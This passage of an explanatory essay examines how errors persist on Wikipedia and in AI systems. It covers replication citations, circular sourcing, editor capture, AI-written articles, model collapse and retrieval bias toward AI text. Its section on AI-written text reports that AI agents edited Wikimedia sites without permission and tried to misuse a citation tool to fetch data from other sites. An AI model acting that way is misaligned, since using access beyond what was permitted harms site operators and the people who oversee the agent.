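Editors may also fail to update an article after new evidence appears. In a May 2026 pilot count, *Wikipedia citations to FReD replication pairs*, Lukas Wallrich searched English Wikipedia for 1,797 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. He found 422 of them cited in 798 articles. Only 54 of the 422 (12.8%) were cited in at least one article that also cited a replication of the study.

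| Replication results | Studies in the search | Cited on English Wikipedia | With a replication cited on the same page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 757 | 156 | 19 (12.2%) |
| At least one failure | 630 | 177 | 29 (16.4%) |
| Mixed | 393 | 86 | 6 (7.0%) |

The gap between 16.4% and 12.2% could be due to chance. The studies with a failed replication were also more likely to appear on Wikipedia at all (28% against 21%). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the controversy over a failed replication may attract editors, or the studies may already have been better known.

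Some articles do report failures well. The article on "power posing", the claim that expansive postures change people's behaviour and hormones, has a section on failed replications. By contrast, 11 articles cite a 2016 study of racial bias in judgements of pain, but none cites its failed replication.

The count covers only the English edition and finds only papers identified by a DOI, the standard code for a digital publication. It therefore misses some famous studies that articles mention by name, and replications that they discuss without a DOI. Wallrich guesses that the true share is between 8% and 12%. The count also treats a study's replication as cited if a single article cites both, even if ten others cite only the original.

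It also doesn't record when editors added each citation. An editor who cited a study in 2010 couldn't have mentioned a replication from 2020, although someone could have added it since. Some omissions matter little, because articles may cite a classic such as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as history rather than current evidence. Even so, these results resemble what researchers have found in journals, where papers that cite a study that failed to replicate usually don't mention the failure.

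### Circular sourcing

A false claim on Wikipedia can also spread to publications that Wikipedia then cites as evidence for it. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was "also known as" the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name as a joke. *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (Randall, 2014), a *New Yorker* article, reports that British newspapers and a university press book later used the name. The Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 *Telegraph* piece as a source for it.

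All the evidence for the claim still came from one student's joke, although the claim had improved by the usual standard because it now had a reputable source instead of none.

This case comes closer to proving lock-in than most historical cases, because we can make a good guess at what would have happened from another starting point. If Breves had kept the joke to himself, an editor who proposed the name in 2014 would probably have found no source for it, and others could have rejected it. The name's earlier appearance on Wikipedia led to the sources that later kept it there. Unlike a false claim about an animal's diet, though, a nickname can become real if enough people use it.

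Editors can check for circular sourcing by using the page history to find when a claim first entered Wikipedia, then looking for older sources. If there are none, the later sources may have copied the claim from Wikipedia. The check is simple, but it only happens if somebody suspects a claim that already has a respectable citation.

### Editors who disagree

Editors with different views may be more likely to challenge one another's claims. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) tested whether politically mixed groups write better articles. They inferred editors' politics from how much each contributed to articles on conservative and liberal subjects, and a survey of editors supported this measure. They then compared groups of editors across articles on politics, social issues and science.

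Articles had higher quality ratings when their editors included a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives than when the editors leaned the same way. The effect was clearest in political articles but also appeared in science articles. Mixed groups had longer debates on talk pages, focused more on the content and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. The rules may have helped by giving opponents a way to settle arguments without agreeing about politics.

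The study doesn't show that adding opponents to an article would improve it, because important subjects may attract both a wider range of editors and more careful work, and editors who couldn't cooperate may have left. Wikipedia's quality scale also rewards thorough coverage, good organisation and many citations, so a high rating doesn't guarantee accuracy.

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu tracked the political slant of about 28,000 articles on American politics. They counted phrases that one party's members of Congress used more often than the other's, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same tax. On average, the articles leaned towards Democratic language in Wikipedia's early years, and this lean shrank over the following decade.

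The slant of most articles changed little. The average moved towards neutrality mainly because people added articles that leaned the other way. If ten articles lean two points to the left and editors add ten that lean two points to the right, the encyclopedia's average is neutral, but every article is still slanted.

Later work found more improvement from editing. When Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopædia Britannica* in 2018, Wikipedia's articles were more biased overall, but the gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. In *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021), Greenstein, Gu and Zhu attributed 80% to 90% of the shift toward more moderate content to changes in who contributed, as the most slanted editors became less active. Individual editors changed their own slant much less. Phrase counts can reveal partisan language, but they don't measure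 whether an article is accurate.

### Control by a small group

Even when Wikipedia works well, a small group does much of the writing. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that the 0.1% of editors with the most edits had written 44% of the words that readers saw. This concentration becomes dangerous when other editors can't overrule the group.

For years, editors couldn't correct some errors on Croatian Wikipedia. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment. The assessment found that a small group of administrators and editors had controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020. The group promoted nationalist views and played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War as an ally of Nazi Germany. When other editors objected, the group reverted their changes and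 blocked them from editing.

In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised students not to use Croatian Wikipedia because much of its content was false. The errors persisted because the administrators who controlled the edition could stop anyone from correcting the articles. They also drove away editors who might have outvoted them. Their control ended around 2020, after editors banned the most influential administrator.

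*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian one, which was similar in size and age and faced similar pressures but largely avoided capture. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed editors and identified three conditions that together had made the Croatian edition vulnerable: it was an attractive target, its early leaders were reluctant to share power, and its editors relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. These explanations are retrospective and based on a few cases. But both editions ran the same software, so open editing was not enough to protect the Croatian one.

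A dispute about the English edition is harder to judge. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023) argued that a small group of committed editors had distorted articles on Jews and Poles during the Second World War by exaggerating Polish help for Jews, playing down Polish antisemitism and blaming Jews for their own persecution. Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist and experienced Wikipedia editor whom the essay criticised, replied in *Holocaust Studies*. He disputed its evidence, objected to its reliance on claims by a banned editor, and rejected its account of a coordinated campaign.

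Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers, investigated in 2023 and sanctioned several editors for their conduct. It doesn't rule on article content, so it didn't decide whose account of the history was right.

Errors on this subject can last regardless of what editors intend. In 2019 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that English Wikipedia had for 15 years presented as fact the false claim that the Nazis gassed large numbers of Poles at a camp in Warsaw. The English edition has far more editors than the Croatian one, but few of them can check Polish-language sources on wartime history. A small group can therefore greatly influence a specialised topic, even without special powers.

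### Text that AI systems write

Language models make it much easier to write something that looks like a careful article. In November 2025 the English edition adopted a narrow guideline that editors should not use them "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In March 2026 a broader rule prohibited using them to write or rewrite article text, with exceptions for basic copyediting and translation.

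Nobody knows exactly how much of Wikipedia's text is AI-written. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) ran detection software on new articles from August 2024 and flagged more than 5% of those in English. The software was set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so people probably wrote a few of the flagged articles. Models and Wikipedia's rules have changed a great deal since.

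Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, has examined what goes wrong in AI-generated text. It considers accuracy more important than style, because other editors can easily improve the style of an accurate article. The organisation ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 new articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), Wiki Education's summary of the findings, reports that invented references were relatively rare. More often, a plausible sentence cited a real source that didn't support it. Wiki Education's staff spent considerable time removing or shortening the flagged articles.

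Teachers have seen the same problem. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the art historian Oliver Wunsch describes finding it in every AI-flagged text he checked. Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, explains that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to match a particular claim with a particular source. An article can therefore be mostly true and still give readers no reliable way to check it.

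AI also makes the quality of writing a less reliable guide to contributors. Ross says editors once judged them partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Promoting a company in Wikipedia's neutral style used to take effort, but language models now make it easy to do on a large scale. This favours errors like the long-lived hoaxes, which looked convincing but had no substance.

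Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair such text. 林承志 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* ("Wikipedia volunteers clean up AI articles"), describes an AI-written passage in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French publications that were unrelated to its claims, and the French one was about a different organism. In an October 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, a co-founder of the group said that volunteers now check page histories and sources as well as looking for stock phrases.

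Software can suggest where to look, but people still have to read the sources. On the English Wikipedia, a high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify speedy deletion, because detectors make mistakes and people sometimes write like language models. If an article has 20 citations and each takes ten minutes to check, verifying it takes more than three hours, even if generating it took only a minute. Reverting the text still takes one click, so Wikipedia's old advantage over vandals now depends on how willing editors are to delete text without checking all of it.

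In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had also edited its sites without permission. It believed OpenAI operated them. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement that the edits weren't on pages visible to general readers. The incident is therefore not evidence that these agents spread false claims in articles, although the foundation warned that agents could make misleading edits at scale.

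### Fewer people on the page

*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8% while visits from AI bots have grown. Co-founder Jimmy Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster". The Wikimedia Foundation had reported a fall of about the same size in October 2025 and attributed it partly to search engines that use AI to answer questions directly.

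Fewer visitors could mean slower corrections. Suppose that one in 1,000 visitors who see a certain error fixes it. On average, about 1,000 people see the error before it is fixed, whether the article is popular or obscure. An 8% fall in traffic doesn't change that number, but it makes the repair take about 9% longer. If as many people see the claim in a chatbot's answer as on Wikipedia, the total rises to about 2,000. The effect could be larger if fewer visitors also means fewer new editors.

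Ross adds that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles attractive targets for manipulation. People who read a chatbot's answer don't see the article's page history or the arguments on its talk page, and they can't edit the answer.

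## Training AI models on AI-written text

AI-written text can end up in the training data of later AI systems. People paste it into articles, code and web pages, and developers collect much of their training text from the web, where they can't reliably tell human writing from AI writing. A new language model may then learn an earlier model's errors and add its own.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term "model collapse" for the decline of models trained on other models' output in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, models lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Learning from a limited number of samples is enough to cause collapse, but models can also deteriorate because they are too simple for the data or because training is imperfect.

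### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose the model is only a bell curve, defined by its mean and variance. We draw M numbers from the true curve, fit a new curve to them, draw M numbers from the new curve, and repeat, throwing away the old numbers each time.

The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. It estimates the variance as the numbers' average squared distance from their own average. Measured from the true mean, that distance would be σ² on average, where σ² is the true variance. But the sample's average itself misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of σ²/M, and the estimate leaves this part out. Its expected value is therefore σ²(1 − 1/M), and after n rounds the expected variance is

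σ²(1 − 1/M)ⁿ.

With M = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds. If the centre of the curve stayed in place, the share of draws more than two original standard deviations from it would fall from 4.6% to about 0.1%.

As the curve narrows, its centre also drifts away from the true mean, because each new curve is centred on the average of a random sample. After 100 rounds, the centre's expected squared distance from the true mean equals the 63% of the original variance that the curve has lost, which is a typical distance of roughly 0.8 original standard deviations.

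Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias in the variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. The random errors compound from round to round, so a variance that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of where it began. With M = 100, the median curve loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, while a few very wide curves keep the average from falling.

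Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With M samples per round, the expected variance takes about M rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value, so with a million samples it would take about a million rounds. Common facts are therefore fairly safe from sampling error in a large training set, but rare facts can still be lost. If one text in a million mentions a fact, a sample of a million texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it does, later models trained only on text descended from that sample can't recover the fact.

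Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles, then trained each generation on text from the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the models' error on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Some of the output was much worse than these figures suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

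### Adding new text to the old

Developers can keep their old training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of replacing the data in every round and of adding each model's output to all the earlier data.

They analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between d input variables and an outcome. Each round supplies T data points, and random noise with variance σ² affects each outcome. Let c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), which is the expected error of a model fitted to the original data. Earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that if each round's output replaces the old data, the error after n rounds is c × n. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate, it is

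c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive, so their noise moves the fit by 1/i as much. The error is squared, which turns 1/i into 1/i², and these terms have a finite sum.

The amount of data explains only part of the difference. If developers discard the old data but generate enough synthetic data each time to match the growing size of the accumulated pool, the error grows slowly but without limit.

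| Treatment of old data | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the same amount | 10c | 100c | none |
| Replace with a growing amount | about 2.9c | about 5.2c | none |
| Keep everything and add | 1.55c | 1.63c | 1.64c |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Replacing earlier data with model-written text raised the error on test stories, while adding model-written text to the earlier data kept the error level or lowered it. The original data were simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test measured how well the models preserved their starting data, which did not have to be human-written.

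These results are consistent with the 2024 collapse theorem, which assumes that each generation is trained only on the previous one's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that models deteriorate under that assumption. Part of the dispute is over the definition of model collapse, since Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

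A bounded error can still be large. In the regression example, the error ends up 64% higher than with the original data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data leaves a model worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on accumulating pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly. The generators still produced the main differences between faces but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

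### Mixtures of human and AI-written text

The other main remedy that *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes is to keep adding new real data. Earlier studies of this remedy discarded old data or assumed that developers could tell real from synthetic data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed what happens when developers keep all the data and can't tell which is real.

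Their model is again a bell curve. It starts with real samples. Each round adds a batch, with a share α drawn from the latest fitted curve and the rest from the true one, then fits a new curve to the whole unlabelled pool. The fit converges on the truth for any fixed α below 1, however small the share of real data. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with purely real data. If more than half is synthetic, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/N^(2(1 − α)).

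| Synthetic share of each batch | How many times larger the pool must become to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 32 |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ |

Convergence is therefore of no practical use when 99% of the data is synthetic. It can also fail if the share of real data keeps falling. If that share is 1/√t in round t, too little new information arrives to ever remove all the error. If it falls more slowly, as 1/log t, the fit still converges. With no new real data, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value.

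Labels would help most when real data are scarce but still arriving. A simulated pool of a million samples, 90% of them synthetic, gave only about a thousandth as much information about the mean as its real samples would have given alone. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixed data. More real data gave better images, as the theory predicts. But when most of the data were synthetic, the images eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

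### Rare content and false claims

In these studies, "real" data are samples from the true distribution. Human writing is real in that people produced it, but it contains false claims, and a language model that matches it perfectly will repeat them. Losing rare content and entrenching a false claim are therefore separate harms.

Suppose that 70% of the texts about a disease give the wrong cause and 30% give the right one. A language model that accurately reproduces this mix is wrong 70% of the time. If each later model learns only from samples of the previous model's output, one of the two explanations eventually disappears by chance. According to Shumailov and colleagues' analysis of such loops, an explanation's probability of surviving equals its original share, so the false one has a 70% chance. If it survives, the training data no longer contain the correct explanation, and later models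 cannot recover it from them.

Chance alone would do this slowly, taking about 1,200 rounds on average with 1,000 texts in each round. Keeping the original texts would prevent it, but would also keep the false claim in circulation. Old data preserve both rare truths and common errors, so removing the errors requires some way to select between claims.

### What a filter can remove

Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it. Suppose a filter keeps a false statement with probability ψ and a true one with probability φ. Filtering then multiplies the expected odds of false to true statements by ψ/φ. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to a claim that is false in 20% of the texts if each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data.

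| Filter | Keeps false version | Keeps true version | False after one round | False after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable check | 10% | 90% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Strict, but unable to tell them apart | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Shares the model's error | 90% | 10% | 69% | 95% |

The second filter discards nine-tenths of the texts and improves nothing. The third turns a minority error into the standard answer in one round.

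Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved a related result for a program that learns to sort examples into two classes from synthetic labels. With unlimited data, it learns the correct rule if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and the exact opposite if the share is above this. At the threshold, half of the surviving labels are wrong. A filter that passes true and false labels equally often leaves the threshold at 50%, however strict it is. If false labels are half as likely to pass as true ones, the threshold rises to 67%. The formula describes a filter's average performance, so a filter can be good enough overall and still favour the wrong side on a particular claim.

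A model's confidence in its own answers can be a poor filter for accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it generated 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%.

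An outside calculation served as an external check, and training a new model only on answers that passed it nearly doubled accuracy. Without the check, a new model did worse than the old one, even though it trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the old one.

Self-selection did help in another of their experiments, in which Meta's language model Llama-2 summarised news articles. Keeping the summaries that Llama-2 rated most probable produced a better model, while selection by the stronger Llama-3 did about as well as picking at random. But Llama-2 chose among articles it had not trained on, so the articles added new information, and it favoured ones that were easy to learn from. The experiment scored summaries by their overlap with human-written ones, so it doesn't show that a model can remove its own factual errors.

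Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a regression model that learns only from synthetic data accepted by a verifier, which may be a person or another AI model. Filtering initially reduces random error, so even a slightly biased verifier can improve the model early on. But over many rounds, as the amount of verified data grows, the fitted relationship converges on the one the verifier rates most plausible, whether or not it is true. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but does not change the result.

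Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own output, filtered by a verifier. After 40 rounds, it scored 21.2 on a measure of image error, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The best verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so it supplied information that the generator lacked. With weaker verifiers, the generator's performance plateaued early or declined. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in mathematical reasoning when developers filtered the data with an answer-scoring model but used the same amount of data in every round.

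Even the best verifier in the digit experiment rejected too many images of the kinds that were harder to generate, which reduced variety. A filter can therefore keep out bad examples and still speed up the loss of rare content.

In the examples so far, the filter stays the same, but a filter trained on the same texts as the model it checks may favour a false claim more strongly as more texts repeat it. In the simplest case, it favours whichever version most of the texts support, so a falsehood dies out if it starts in less than half of them and becomes locked in if it starts in more than half. An external check, such as calculating an eigenvalue, prevents this because its result doesn't depend on how many texts repeat the wrong value.

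### People and language models sharing one archive

People also learn from the text that language models help to write. In January 2026 Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) published *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, a mathematical model of people and language models that write for, and learn from, one archive. It tracks five quantities:

- the size of the archive, K;
- its average quality, q;
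- the skill of the language model;
- the average skill of people, H;
- the number of questions people ask the language model, Q.

The archive grows at the rate

dK/dt = α_H H + α_A Q g − δK,

where α_H and α_A set how much people and the language model write, g is the share of AI text that the archive admits, and δ is the rate at which material becomes obsolete. Human contributions pull quality toward a fixed high level, and AI contributions pull it toward the accuracy of the language model's answers. The language model improves with a larger, better archive and with human feedback. People learn from both the archive and the language model, and ask fewer questions as they become more skilled.

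Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated nine settings. The four below show the effect of reversing the balance of writing, the balance of learning, or both.

| Setting | Writing rates, people and AI | Learning rates, from archive and from AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy growth | 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.03 | The archive and human skill grow |
| Inverted flow | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.03 | Quality and AI skill fall, and human skill stalls |
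| Inverted learning | 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.03 and 0.05 | Human skill and quality stop improving |
| Both | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.03 and 0.05 | Quality and both kinds of skill fall, and questions surge |

Nettasinghe and Zhao call the two inversions tipping points, but the simulations don't locate a threshold because the writing rates change tenfold from one setting to the next. They also don't test for lock-in, since all nine start from the same values. The two writing rates are in different units, one per unit of human skill and the other per question, so a higher rate for AI doesn't necessarily mean that AI writes more than people.

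AI text lowers quality in this model by assumption, because the accuracy of AI answers equals the archive's quality multiplied by a number below 1. In these simulations that number is at most 0.73, so AI answers are always at least 27% less accurate than the archive. The model therefore excludes language models that find and fix errors in the archive.

The first intervention is a stricter gate for AI text. In the healthy setting, raising the accuracy threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 improved the archive's quality and the language model's skill, but left the archive smaller. The system also recovered with a stricter gate when both balances were inverted, but that simulation also raised the human writing rate fivefold and cut the AI rate from 0.5 to 0.3, so the gate may not fully explain the recovery. The gate admits less AI text when average accuracy is low, but the text it admits is no more accurate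 than the text it rejects.

With the second lever, stronger training on human feedback, the language model kept improving while the archive got worse. The equations assume that this feedback works equally well however little people know. If people get worse at judging answers as they lose skill, the benefit could be much smaller. The third lever is for people to learn more from the archive and less from AI answers, which raises quality in the mathematical model.

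Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the equation for archive size to English Wikipedia, using monthly counts of new pages, active editors and page views from the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The estimated human writing rate fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the AI rate rose from almost zero to 0.96.

Nettasinghe and Zhao used page views as a proxy for questions to language models and fixed the settings for answer accuracy, archive quality and the gate in advance. They did not measure how many pages AI had written. The higher AI rate therefore means that, after ChatGPT's release, the number of new pages followed page views and the assumed growth in AI accuracy more closely, and the number of editors less closely. AI writing could cause such a change, but so could other changes in how people use and edit Wikipedia. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the fit a proof of concept, not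 a causal test. The detector study by Brooks and colleagues is more direct evidence of AI writing on Wikipedia, but it didn't measure the articles' accuracy.

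## AI systems that search and rank AI-written text

An error on a web page can reach a language model's answers without retraining, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software adds text from some of the results to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both, usually with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

A false page can affect a model's answers as soon as a search engine has indexed it, because retrieval changes what the model reads before answering and doesn't require retraining. ChatGPT relied on such a page when it said the phantom education article was real. A correction can take effect just as quickly, unless other pages have already copied the error.

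A page has to pass four stages to appear as a source in an answer. First, the search engine must add it to its index, the collection of pages it searches. A ranking program then orders the indexed pages by how well they seem to match the question. The system passes the model only the top pages, or short passages from them. Finally, the model cites only some of these. A page can pass all four stages without anyone checking whether it is true. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that retrieved documents can lend authority to an answer even when the cited passages don't support it.

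### When AI-written pages fill the results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company NAVER, simulated these stages in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public dataset of search questions, and collected ten web pages for each through Google. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 articles per question by combining original pages and including their distinctive keywords, as a content farm might. Yu and colleagues added these articles one at a time until they made up two-thirds of the pool.

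At each stage, a ranking program picked ten pages and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. One ranking program was BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by how well their words match the question, and the other was GPT-5-nano itself.

| Ranker | AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten | AI share of cited pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
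| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

With BM25, AI-written pages ended up outnumbering the originals by 2 to 1 in the pool, about 4 to 1 in the top ten and nearly 7 to 1 among cited pages. Ranking and citation therefore each favoured the AI-written pages.

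Answers stayed about as accurate as before, partly because the AI-written articles were more often correct than the original pages. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, compared both with reference answers and judged 67% of the articles correct, against 52% of the original pages. If the top-ten pages were typical of their pools, the share of correct pages in the top ten rose from 52% to about 64%, yet the answers hardly improved. One possible reason is that the articles recombined pages already in the pool and so added little new evidence.

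Yu and colleagues call the result a collapse in the variety of sources, but they inferred it from the AI-written share and did not count how many different claims or independent sources remained. Average accuracy would be a poor way to detect such a loss. Suppose ten chatbots each answer 70% of questions correctly, so their average accuracy is 70% whether or not they share a source. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about the same question is about six in a million, so comparing their answers will nearly always expose an error. If all ten rely on one article, that chance is 30%, and comparing their answers exposes no errors.

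In a second simulation, the added articles were clickbait in which GPT-5-nano had replaced facts with plausible falsehoods. With BM25, they made up 24% of the top ten when they were half of the pool and 19% when they were two-thirds. The GPT-5-nano ranker kept out almost all of them. They may have matched the questions less well because they were written without the original pages, so this result doesn't show that the ranker could detect falsehoods. About a third of the articles in the first simulation were also wrong, and the same ranker strongly favoured the group they belonged to.

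Answer accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6% in the second simulation. The drop may be chance, since accuracy with the other ranker varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though that ranker put almost no false articles in the top ten. The answering model rarely cited the false articles that BM25 ranked in the top ten, which partly made up for BM25's ranking errors.

### Why some rankers favour machine-written text

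Many search systems use dense retrievers, which turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how closely the numbers match. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a pattern they called source bias. A later explanation was that retrievers favour low-perplexity text, whose words a language model can easily predict.

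Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result but noticed that all the retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people marked the passages relevant to each question. They therefore tested retrievers before and after such training. The table shows how often one of them, Contriever, ranked the human-written or the AI-written version of the right passage first on a set of general questions. In the remaining cases, another passage came first.

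| Contriever's training | Human version first | AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| No marked examples | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human-written passages from the test's own dataset | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| AI rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Before training on MS MARCO or AI rewrites, the retrievers had no consistent preference between human and AI-written text. Both kinds of training moved most of them toward AI-written text, though one retriever trained on rewrites still favoured human text on the general questions. As AI-written text spreads on the web, retrievers trained on it may therefore learn to favour it.

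Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern in a larger test. All five retrievers trained mainly on examples labeled for relevance favored AI-written text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Eight other retrievers had mixed preferences, but the three that the team then trained on the labeled search dataset MS MARCO all shifted toward AI text. One member of the team works at the Chinese search company Baidu.

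One proposed explanation for why retrievers favor AI-written text is that they learn to use style as a shortcut for judging relevance. In the MS MARCO dataset, the passages that people marked as relevant are on average more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. AI-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to reward this style will also reward AI text.

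Predictability alone explains very little of the preference for AI text. Its correlation with the scores of the five retrievers was at most 0.033 in absolute value, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers scored the more predictable of two matched passages higher only about half the time or less. There is better evidence for a shortcut in the numbers retrievers use to represent passages. Huang and colleagues found that replacing a human passage with its AI version shifted these numbers in much the same direction as replacing an irrelevant passage with a relevant one. Removing the part of each passage's score that came from this direction cut the average preference for AI text by 33% to 90%, depending on the retriever.

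Training with irrelevant examples in the same style as the relevant ones also reduced the preference, though the retrievers then found relevant passages less reliably. The bias therefore comes from how engineers train retrievers.

Both teams ran laboratory tests on pairs of passages with matching meanings, so the tests measured which source the systems preferred, not whether they favored true claims. If both versions make the same claim, readers learn much the same thing from either. The choice matters more if the AI version introduced an error, or if human authors stop publishing because nobody sees their pages.

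### Models that retrieve their own articles

Rankers determine what a language model reads, but the model can also favour some pages over others when it writes the answer. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when a model retrieves articles that are based on its own earlier answers. Both work at Graphite Growth, which has a tool for tracking the questions people ask AI systems. Most of the questions they studied compare products, businesses or places, and they note that marketers target such questions. The company therefore probably has a commercial interest in the subject.

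The simulation used 1,019 questions with no single correct answer, such as which Twitch streamers are currently the best. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from a set of web pages. The model then expanded one answer into an article, which joined the pages for the next round. In one version, the article replaced an original page, and in another it joined a growing pool from which a search program picked passages. A third version replaced all the pages with new articles in every round.

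Druck and Smith counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and any other question as collapsed when every pair of answers they sampled said essentially the same thing. By this definition, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. In the largest set, which used the search program on 742 comparison questions, the collapsed share rose from 7% in the first round to 74% in the last. Without the model's own articles, the answers did not collapse.

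A single article written by the model could be enough to collapse the answers to a question. About 3% of comparison questions had collapsed answers with only the original pages, and 23% did when one of the model's own articles replaced one of the five to ten pages. Replacing every page raised the figure only to 29%.

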